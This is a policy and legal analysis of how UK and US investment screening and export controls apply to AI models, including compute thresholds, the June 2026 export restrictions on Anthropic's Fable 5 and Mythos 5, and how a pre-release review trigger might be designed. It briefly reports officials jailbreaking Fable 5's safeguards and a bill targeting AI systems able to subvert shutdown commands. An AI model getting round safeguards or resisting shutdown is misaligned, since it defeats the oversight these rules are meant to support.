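The UK government reviewed 1,220 notified acquisitions during the year and called in only 54 of them, or 4.4 percent, for a full assessment (*Bristows' NSIA report no 5*). It also called in six deals that nobody had notified, a tenth of all its call-ins, so it still needed to search for unreported deals despite the broad trigger.

Even fewer deals end in a final order, which imposes conditions or blocks the deal. The number of final orders fell from 17 to nine, one of which blocked an acquisition. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) suggests the drop may mean that the government is becoming more selective. Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reports that 98.9 percent of transactions went ahead without intervention. Defence accounted for 58 percent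 of notifications.

The low call-in rate gives a sense of the burden a broad rule creates, though it does not prove that 95 percent of the notifications were useless, any more than a high clearance rate does in the United States. The British government receives about a thousand filings a year that lead to no further assessment, and the parties to compulsory ones cannot lawfully complete their deals until the government approves them.

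Britain may be better at uncovering missed filings. A buyer who completes a notifiable acquisition without approval has a strong reason to apply for retrospective validation, because the acquisition is otherwise void. Britain received 42 retrospective notifications in the latest year, while CFIUS made two formal findings of missed filings in 2025. An American investor who missed a filing still owns the shares and risks a fine by reporting the mistake, so it has less to gain by coming forward. The difference in numbers therefore does not mean that British buyers break the rule more often.

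Describing a sector in words causes its own problems, as the definition of artificial intelligence shows. The 2021 regulations cover companies that do research on AI, or develop or produce goods, software or technology that use it, for one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; and cyber security. A company that trains a model to write marketing copy falls outside the definition, while one that makes software to count customers in a shop may fall inside it. The definition sets no minimum for the model's size or ability, so a deal involving a simple tracking tool can require a notification, while one involving a far more capable general model might not if its developer does not intend it for any of the three purposes.

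AI nevertheless ranked fifth among the sectors the government called in most often in 2024–25, after defence, military and dual-use goods, advanced materials and energy (*Mondaq's Developing trends from the latest annual report*). That suggests that some AI acquisitions do raise security concerns, but it does not mean that the definition picks them out efficiently. A sector can also produce many call-ins because its definition covers many companies.

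The UK government has proposed to narrow compulsory notification for AI while widening it for data centres and advanced materials, according to Goodwin. In August 2026, Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* described the changes to the regime as still expected. The wider package is meant to reduce the burden on companies while responding to new security concerns. A narrower AI definition should spare some ordinary software companies a filing, and the government could still call in acquisitions outside that definition.

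## When export and investment rules reached AI models

Britain's definition of AI depends on what a company uses it for. US officials have instead tried describing a technique in detail, counting the computing operations used to train a model, and naming one company's products. Each US approach had different consequences for a foreign investor in the developer.

### Software for satellite images

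The temporary control on satellite-image software covered only tools that customers used to train a neural network themselves. A general model that can already recognize trucks in a satellite photograph does the same job without that training, so the control would not have covered it.

The software was a critical technology while the control lasted, but its developers' foreign investors did not always have to file. Under the industry codes, a start-up that sold its imaging program to city planners would probably have had no tie to a listed industry. The license test replaced the codes in October 2020. From then until the control expired, a German fund that agreed to take a board seat at the start-up would have had to file unless an exemption applied, because exporting the software to Germany required a license. A British fund could have avoided filing if it met the conditions for an excepted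 investor.

### Model weights above 10^26 operations

In January 2025 BIS moved from controlling one kind of software to controlling the most advanced AI models in general, by adding an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, to the Commerce Control List. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and the model's architecture can run the model. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the entry covers closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training used more than 10^26 computational operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, would take about 116 days to perform that many.

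The threshold could rise without an amendment. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that the control excluded all open-weight models, which anyone can download, and any closed model less powerful than the most advanced open-weight one, even if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations. There is little point in controlling a model if foreign buyers can download a better one. If power tracks training compute and a developer released an open-weight model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 would no longer be controlled.

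Under the moving threshold, a company's status for CFIUS purposes would have depended on its competitors. The parties to an investment would have had to compare the developer's model with the best open-weight model on the day they signed.

Weights above the threshold would count as critical technology, because BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* put the license requirement in section 742.6 of the export regulations, which deals with regional stability. A new license exception, AIA, let companies based in the United States and some allied countries export controlled weights without a license to any country not under an arms embargo. But AIA is not one of the three license exceptions that excuse investors from filing with CFIUS. A US developer could therefore have exported its weights to Japan without applying for a license, while a Japanese investor seeking a seat on its board would ordinarily have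 had to file.

None of this took hold in practice. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but BIS gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced plans to rescind and replace the rule. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

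Lawyers disagree about how to describe the result. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, treats the rule as rescinded. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), calls the result a policy of non-enforcement. Pillsbury thinks companies are left to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance.

The difference matters for CFIUS's license test. A promise not to punish unlicensed exports does not repeal the license requirement, so if the entry is still in the regulations, a literal reader could conclude that an export to the investor would need a license. On that reading, some foreign investors in the leading US AI companies have had to file declarations since 2025. Still, it would be strange for one agency to fine investors over a control that another has publicly disowned. A cautious investor could file anyway.

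### Training compute in the rules on investment abroad

The Treasury also has a program covering US investment in Chinese technology companies. The program has used training compute as a threshold since January 2, 2025, when the *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* took effect. The AI part of the rule has two tiers.

| What the Chinese company develops | What the US investor must do |
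|---|---|
| An AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations | Not invest |
| An AI system trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Not invest |
| An AI system of any size made solely or intended for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | Not invest |
| Any other AI system trained with more than 10^23 operations | Notify the Treasury within 30 days after closing |
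| Any other AI system intended for certain uses, such as cybersecurity or controlling robots | Notify the Treasury within 30 days after closing |

Investors who must notify the Treasury of an outbound investment do not need its approval. The program, unlike CFIUS, has no case-by-case review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. Notifications help the Treasury learn where US money is going. It received about 100 in the program's first 21 months, covering both AI and semiconductors, according to its 2026 proposal for new rules, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations*.

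That proposal, which the Treasury released on October 22, 2026, would drop the compute thresholds and ban US investment in any AI system in the countries concerned, whatever the system's size or purpose. The Treasury has to write rules to match the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which gave the program a statutory basis in December 2025. *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, explains that the proposal drops the thresholds because the technology is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, exceeded the reporting threshold in 2020, when it took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, so the threshold was out of date as a sign of advanced work before it took effect.

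The thresholds based on use had a different weakness. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury never defined what it meant by controlling robotic systems. The proposed definition of an AI system covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones.

A definition that wide avoids the problem of aging thresholds because it doesn't try to single out the most advanced models. That may be tolerable in a program that covers few countries. According to the law firm Wiley's alert, *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), the program covers China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and the proposal would add Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. British regulators, whose rules cover buyers of every nationality, are proposing to narrow their AI definition.

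The current thresholds remain in force until the Treasury issues a final rule, which the law requires by March 13, 2027. Comments on the proposal close on December 7, 2026.

Neither version of the outbound program requires a foreign investor in a US developer to file with CFIUS. The six categories of critical technology do not include the outbound program's list, so training a model with 10^25 or 10^27 operations does not by itself make a US company a critical technology business. The Treasury runs both programs but has never applied the outbound program's compute test to CFIUS filings.

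### The letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two AI models by name, both made by Anthropic, a company in San Francisco. Anthropic had kept Mythos 5 from wide release because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on June 9, was a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards meant to block that kind of work. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, quotes a person close to the company as saying that Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the government before release and had its approval.

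On June 12, ten days after Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with the government before release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. This is a private notice that a company now needs a license for particular exports. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and The Straits Times published its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before sending or releasing the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered releases to foreign citizens working in Anthropic's offices, unless they were permanent residents.

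Lutnick cited the part of section 1758 that allows interim controls on emerging technology. He also cited 15 CFR 744.22(b), which lets BIS require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Lutnick did not explain the immediate cause. Anthropic said officials believed they had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. It said the method had turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company had no way to block only foreign users on short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone that night.

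Two days later, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and talks continued for two weeks. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. Legion argued that the government's letter exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

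On June 26 Lutnick eased the requirement for Mythos 5 only, allowing Anthropic to give the model again to certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and its own foreign staff. On June 30 he withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that the company had agreed in return to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future releases, and report malicious activity.

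Legion then dropped its suit, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, describes in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court ruled on whether the letter was lawful.

S&P Global (2026) reports that when asked in July how the decision had been made, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. He said the State, Defense and Energy Departments help decide license applications, but BIS does not need their approval for an is-informed letter. He also said BIS relied on a technical assessment from elsewhere in the Commerce Department, where the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models.

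Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. A worldwide ban on one company's product was new, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce had already used such letters fairly regularly. The earlier letters usually concerned sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and public rules often followed.

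The Anthropic letter also did not cover competing models. That month, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. A request does not create a license requirement, so it could not affect OpenAI's foreign investors under the CFIUS rule.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Most people who use Fable 5 never receive a copy of it. They type a question, and Anthropic's computers run the model and send back an answer over the internet. The legal dispute was mainly about whether Anthropic exports anything when it serves a foreign user this way.

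BIS had long treated remote use of software as outside export controls if the user receives no technology or source code. It took this view in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in 2026, according to Mondaq. Harvard Law Review also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a person with only potential access to technology has not received it. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks that power now.

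The government's best response is probably to point to distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do this with its models. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, remote access starts to resemble handing over the technology.

Harvard Law Review finds this argument unpersuasive because of how the rules treat ordinary programs. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States covers source code, the text that programmers write, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. With enough labor, an engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from the object code. If that possibility does not bring object code under the rule, the possibility of distillation should not bring a chat session under it either. The comparison is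 fair, although distillation can be automated and the export rules never had to deal with it at scale.

Another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that a single answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. This would avoid the argument over access, because a user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's controls applied to the models, not their answers, and he did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone make.

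The ground based on military intelligence had a separate weakness. The regulation concerns users from a short list of countries, but Lutnick applied it to all foreigners, including Canadians. Mondaq accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground.

The letter's legal basis was stronger for people who had access to the weights. An engineer who handles the weights receives the technology itself, which probably counts as a release, according to Harvard Law Review. A narrower letter, limited to the weights and the foreign staff who work with them, would have avoided much of the dispute. But it would have left Fable 5 available to the public, and public use was what worried the government.

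To apply CFIUS's license test, the parties can ask whether Anthropic would need a license to send the investor the model's weights, so the result does not depend on whether remote access counts as an export.

### Eighteen days as critical technology

Because Lutnick cited section 1758, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may have fallen into CFIUS's sixth category of critical technology for the 18 days between the letter and its withdrawal. No court has ruled on this, so any answer depends on how one interprets the text.

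The wording suggests that the answer is yes. The CFIUS definition covers technology that Commerce controls under section 1758 and does not require an entry on a published list. Lutnick used a form of interim control that the statute mentions, a notice to a single company, and he cited the provision. That answer also fits Congress's wish for CFIUS to look beyond the existing lists.

The strongest argument that the letter did not make the models critical technologies is that Commerce may have skipped the interagency process for identifying section 1758 technologies. Kessler said that no interagency review preceded the letter, and the public had no chance to comment. If the agencies never identified the models as emerging technology, the letter was not a proper use of section 1758. It would then rest only on the military intelligence ground, and a control based on who might use an item does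 not make the item a critical technology, just as a buyer's presence on the Entity List does not.

That argument is good against Commerce but weaker as a defense for an investor who failed to file. Kessler was describing how BIS approves letters, and Commerce might have argued that the agencies had identified advanced AI as an emerging technology earlier. Artificial intelligence was one of the 14 groups in Commerce's 2018 request for comments. A government order also normally binds people until the government withdraws it or a court sets it aside, so investors who treated it as void would have risked a fine.

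Two smaller points also support the negative answer. BIS's count of technologies it has controlled under section 1758 shows none for 2025 or 2026, but it also omits some published controls from 2024, so this proves little. A model might also fall outside the term "technology", which the export rules define as information needed to develop, produce or use something. Mondaq notes that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. But BIS has used section 1758 for chemicals and transistors, so the section evidently covers more than that definition.

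On balance, the text supports treating the models as critical technology for the 18 days, though a court that found the letter unlawful might disagree. If they were critical technology, Anthropic became a critical technology business on June 12, and under the license test, exporting the models to any foreign investor would have required a license because the letter covered the whole world.

The duty to file would then have depended on dates. The table uses the example of a private foreign investor who was to receive a board observer's seat at Anthropic and qualified for no exemption. It assumes that Anthropic had no other critical technology.

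| Agreement signed | Planned closing | Last day to file | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 5 | July 10 | June 10 | No, because the models were not controlled at signing |
| June 15 | July 20 | June 20 | Yes |
| June 15 | August 14 | July 15 | Unclear |
| July 2 | August 14 | July 15 | No, because the control had ended |

The third row is unclear because the signing date does not determine whether the license half of the test is met. By July 15 Anthropic no longer needed a license to export the models to anyone, so the parties could argue that they did not have to file. A lawyer would probably advise them to file anyway.

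An investor who signed on June 13 would have been in the worst position. Anthropic had announced an export control order by then but had not published the letter, and Reuters and Bloomberg did not report the order's legal grounds until June 15 and 16.

As a remedy, Mondaq suggests that BIS work out which technical features worry it and publish a control in the temporary 0Y521 category, so that all developers would know the threshold. This would also help foreign investors, who could read the entry before signing.

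### Foreign money in Anthropic

Anthropic had foreign shareholders when the letter arrived, so the question was a practical one. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reported on June 1 that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company chaired by the country's national security adviser, had joined a $65 billion funding round. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund was also an investor. If MGX had signed a binding agreement by then, the letter could not have required it to file on the technology route, even if its money arrived during the 18 days.

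The separate foreign-government test requires the state-backed investor to acquire at least 25 percent of the votes in the US company. The entire $65 billion round was about 7 percent of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, so no investor could have reached that threshold through this round alone.

Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document it filed on October 26, describes ordinary Class A shares with one vote each and a single share, held by a company of its founders, that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. A foreign buyer would find it hard to gain control by buying Class A shares on the market, and a small stake without special rights falls outside CFIUS's reach. The voting structure would not exempt from CFIUS review a foreign partner that negotiated a board seat or access to unpublished technical information.

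The prospectus describes the June controls and warns investors that the government could take similar action again, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. If a second letter cited section 1758, the same filing question would arise for any foreign partner that signed an agreement for such rights while the letter was in force.

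## Choosing what sets off a review of an AI release

Commerce's June letter to Anthropic named two models but gave no test that other developers could apply to their own. A standing rule for AI releases would need one. Its drafters would also have to decide who maintains the test, when it applies, who is exempt, and what a developer may do while officials deliberate. CFIUS has had to settle most of these questions for foreign investment, so its record is a guide to how those choices might work.

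### The order and its unpublished framework

The closest thing the United States has to a release trigger is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs security agencies to build a classified benchmark for AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

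Taking part is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorize a mandatory license. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. CFIUS had the same weakness before 2018, when investors who expected a refusal had little reason to file.

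AI developers have a stronger reason to cooperate than those investors had, because they have seen Commerce impose export controls on a model overnight. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) describes the framework as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. After OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners on June 26, the administration cleared it for a broad launch by July 8, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

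Officials finished the framework around August 1 and previewed it for selected companies on August 4. The White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked for its release. They argued that secrecy favors the biggest laboratories, since officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview.

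The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents in September. On October 30 the government replied that all 30 records it had found were exempt from disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government's index lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and 28 messages to AI laboratories about which partners could have early access. The only record listed on the framework's legal authority is a draft executive order. The public therefore doesn't know what score makes a model "covered" or what happens when the 30 days end.

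### Counting operations

The main alternative to a capability test is a training compute threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Both laws attach continuing duties to the model or its developer, such as assessing serious risks and reporting serious incidents, but neither makes a developer wait for official approval before release.

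A developer can count operations from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the seconds of training. If 10,000 chips each do 10^15 useful operations a second for 46 days, the total is about 4 × 10^25.

It can also calculate the total from the number of parameters in the model and the amount of training data. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, a standard language model does roughly six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust its weights. A model with 3 × 10^11 parameters that trains on 2.2 × 10^13 tokens therefore needs about the same 4 × 10^25 operations.

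The two methods will give different totals. Chips rarely reach their advertised speed, so a developer who multiplies chip time by that speed may overstate the total severalfold. The drafter has to choose a method and say whether the total includes abandoned runs and the computing used to generate training data. Orrick explains that SB 53 settles one such point by adding later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the original run.

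Compute can trigger a review earlier than any capability test can, because a developer knows how much it will use before training starts, when it reserves the chips and chooses the amount of data. The AI Act relies on this by requiring developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the Act's compute threshold, or of learning that it will. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes notice before any frontier training run and argues that the burden would be small, since companies already plan such runs and check them for risk.

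In this respect compute resembles the 5-watt limit on a microwave transistor, which a company can check before it commits itself.

### How well compute tracks capability

Within one company's line of models, more training compute usually produces a stronger model, but the relationship is looser across companies and over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that pace, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about an eighth as many in two years.

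In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours. V3 performed about as well as leading American models on DeepSeek's tests. If each chip did 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run used about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU threshold.

Developers can also improve a model after training by giving it tools, better prompts or a little extra training. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) found that most of the improvements they studied raised performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Any fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. These improvements would add little to the total under a rule that counts compute, as SB 53 does.

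Nor does compute say anything about safeguards. A compute threshold would have treated Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 almost identically.

A fixed threshold therefore misses efficient models that have become dangerous and catches more and more ordinary ones as computing gets cheaper. The Treasury proposes to solve the second problem for investment in China by dropping the threshold, but a release rule without one would cover every chatbot update in the United States.

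### Testing what a model can do

A capability test measures what worries officials, provided someone can define it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, covers systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or can easily be modified to do so. It also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits, and Common Dreams reports that it would prohibit programs able to subvert shutdown commands. A developer could not tell from a specification sheet whether a system meets these criteria, and two competent testers might disagree about what counts as a broad range or an easy modification.

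Executive Order 14409 uses a narrower ability, hacking, which is easier to test because an attack on a test network either works or fails. The result still depends heavily on the test conditions. If a model breaks into a network on 10 percent of its attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure, while one who allows 20 independent attempts has an 88 percent chance of recording at least one success. Access to the right software tools can matter as much as the number of attempts.

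A usable rule would therefore specify the number of attempts, the tools and time allowed, and whether the model's safeguards are on. Developers sometimes give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) versions of their models with reduced safeguards so it can look for national security risks, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. The center, which has since replaced "AI" in its name with "super intelligence", had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026.

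Testing also costs far more than counting. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton considers the center's $15 million budget too small for systematic assessment. If the center spent half of it on 40 models a year, it would have less than $190,000 per model for staff, computing and any specialists. Testing also comes late because it requires a nearly final model.

The two measures work better together. A rule could use a fairly low compute figure to decide which developers must submit a model for testing, and a capability score to decide which models need a review. CFIUS's technology rule also has two steps, in which the parties check the product and then the investor. The low compute figure would miss some efficient models, so the agency would need power to call them in, as CFIUS can with deals that nobody filed. The AI Act allows similar corrections. The Commission can designate a model below the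 threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model poses no such risk.

### Who sets the line, and who can read it

Some proposals for AI oversight cite CFIUS. Four US senators listed it as one possible model for an oversight body in their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), alongside the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency. The campaign group ControlAI mentions a "CFIUS-like coordinating body" as an option in a footnote to *2025 AI Action Plan Comments*. Both use the committee as a model but not its mandatory filing rule. The senators' framework would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or meant for work in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or nuclear technology.

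A committee brings together agencies that understand different risks, but Commerce has been slow to list new technologies for CFIUS, and updates to an AI release trigger could be slow too. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill that never passed, would have been even slower. It required Commerce to recommend changes to the bill's 10^26 definition to Congress at least every two years, but Congress would have had to pass another law to make them.

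A better arrangement would let an agency change the number by regulation and require it to publish a new figure about every six months. If controls expired automatically instead, one could lapse without anyone deciding that it was no longer needed, as the control on satellite-image software did.

Under the order, the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody with the right expertise able to catch the NSA's errors. It proposes that government-funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently, while the agencies make the final decision. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* instead proposes that Congress define each agency's role and give CAISI the lead on evaluation.

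A trigger's basic purpose is to let companies know when they must file, which a secret threshold cannot do. The order partly makes up for this by letting developers ask officials whether a model under development qualifies, whereas CFIUS refuses to answer such questions from investors. That may be enough for companies that talk to the White House regularly, but it is much less useful to a start-up without those contacts.

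The agency could publish the benchmark's standard and keep its tasks secret. The standard would state the skill, the conditions and the passing score, for example breaking into 15 of 20 networks with 20 attempts at each. The 20 networks would stay classified, because developers could train their models on published tasks, and the tasks might reveal which attacks the government fears most.

### The date that fixes a model's status

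CFIUS usually judges whether a technology is critical as of the day the parties sign the deal. An AI release has no signing date, so the drafter has to choose a date for deciding whether a model needs review. Developers want an early date because they book computing and plan launches months ahead, but testers want a later one so they can test the finished model.

The rule could apply the threshold in force when the developer submits a model, while officials test the version the developer intends to release. The developer should be able to rely on that threshold for only a few months. Otherwise a developer who heard that a stricter threshold was coming could submit early and release much later, much as investors could sign agreements before the control on gene-design software took effect.

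The 2024 bill requires a review before deployment, but it defines a covered model partly as one that "is accessible to users in the United States". Under a literal reading, a model that nobody outside the company can use is not yet covered, so a law that copied this text could fail to require a review before deployment.

Later changes to a model need their own rule. As a rough guide, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25. Changes that use far less compute can add substantial ability, so a compute test will miss most of the changes that matter.

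Under the CFIUS rule, a new right of access can trigger a filing even if no shares change hands. An AI rule could likewise require a new check when a developer publishes a model's weights, removes a safeguard or opens a restricted model to the public, even if the model has not changed.

Some risks arise before any release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) cites the unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos, calls pre-release gates "necessary but insufficient", and recommends adding incident reporting. Federal agencies have taken a small step in that direction by issuing 10 voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

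### Whom the rule spares

The simplest exemption is by size. SB 53 has a separate "large developer" category for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the summary site PolicyRisk. Ball (2025) and a co-author, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, explored going further by regulating large developers instead of particular models. A company's revenue and spending are easier to establish than a model's abilities, and they change more slowly.

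Exempting small companies would miss one with an unusually dangerous model, just as the investment rule misses a foreign owner with 24 percent of the votes. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and might need further legislation. The two-step trigger handles this better because its low compute threshold already spares nearly all small companies, so it doesn't need a separate exemption for them.

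It is unclear whether the White House framework covers open-weight models. According to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it covers certain models whose developers do not release their code, but Axios reports that officials discussed open-source models at the August meetings. If the framework excludes open-weight models, it won't apply to the only releases that a developer cannot take back.

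A release rule could include a narrower exemption for a model if an equally capable one is already public, as Commerce's abandoned 2025 control on model weights did. The agency would need to keep a current list of the best public models so that developers don't have to run the comparison themselves.

### When the time runs out

The order does not specify what happens after the 30 days, and the 2024 bill was hardly clearer. The bill gave officials 90 days to review a model after accepting the developer's notice, and set penalties of up to $1 million a day and 10 years in prison for breaking its rules. But it forbade deploying only those models that had already been prohibited, so if officials missed the deadline, the developer would apparently have been free to release its model.

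CFIUS's mandatory filing rule lets a deal close without approval, while Britain's treats an unapproved deal as void. The funding lapse that ended in April 2026 left CFIUS with what Covington (2026) calls a substantial backlog. If these rules applied to AI releases, a similar lapse would halt every covered release under the British rule, while the American rule would let developers release models the government had not examined.

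A mistake can also be harder to reverse than in most investment cases, because nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers.

The drafter can set different defaults for different kinds of release. If the agency misses its deadline, the developer could offer the model through its own servers but would have to wait for the agency's answer before publishing the weights. A senior official could extend the wait once, for a fixed period and with written reasons. This arrangement gives the agency an incentive to finish and limits the damage if it does not.

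### Who checks the developer's answer

The 2024 bill, like CFIUS, relied on self-assessment. The developer would have run a government-designed evaluation and submitted the results. A company that tests its own model has a strong incentive to stop testing once it gets a reassuring score.

Compute is easier to verify because someone else often owns the chips. The senators' framework would have made companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power report major purchases and usage. An agency could compare those reports with a developer's own figure, so it would be hard for the developer to misstate that figure by a large factor. This would work less well for a developer that built its data center years ago.

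Capability could be tested by official testers, independent testers, or auditors paid by the developer. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the six companies in the Trump administration's AI accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed on December 3 to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety. The Federation of American Scientists prefers government-funded research centers, partly because they do not depend on developers for money.

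A missed AI filing would be easier to notice than a missed investment filing, because a developer cannot sell a powerful model to the public in secret. Users and rivals would test it within days, but by then it would already be public.

### A public release has no single recipient

The comparison with CFIUS is weakest on who receives the technology. Many investors don't trigger the license test because of who they are, which keeps many harmless deals out of the mandatory system. A public release goes to everyone, including people in the countries where the United States restricts exports most tightly, so the same test would trigger a review for every public release of a listed model.

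Copying the CFIUS test literally for AI releases would produce a perverse result, because export rules leave most published software and technology outside their scope. A developer who sent its weights to one foreign customer might need a license, while one who posted them on the internet might not.

Without the filter, the trigger depends entirely on how well it describes the model. If the threshold is too low, no friendly-country exemption will remove the unnecessary filings. Losing the filter matters less than it first appears because there are so few leading developers. If the six companies in the accord each released eight covered models or major updates a year, the agency would receive 48 filings, about the same as the 51 compulsory declarations that CFIUS received in 2025. Each would need much more technical work than an investment filing.

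Staged access is the best reply because it restores an identifiable recipient. A developer can offer a model first to government testers, then to named partners, then to customers who prove their identity, then to the public through its own servers, and finally publish the weights. In the first three stages, officials can ask who is about to gain access. The senators' framework would have used a tiered license that allowed open release of low-risk models and limited riskier ones to vetted customers or restricted public use.

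The United States already does a version of this. The 28 withheld messages about trusted partners run from June 25 to September 17, and the first is dated the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6.

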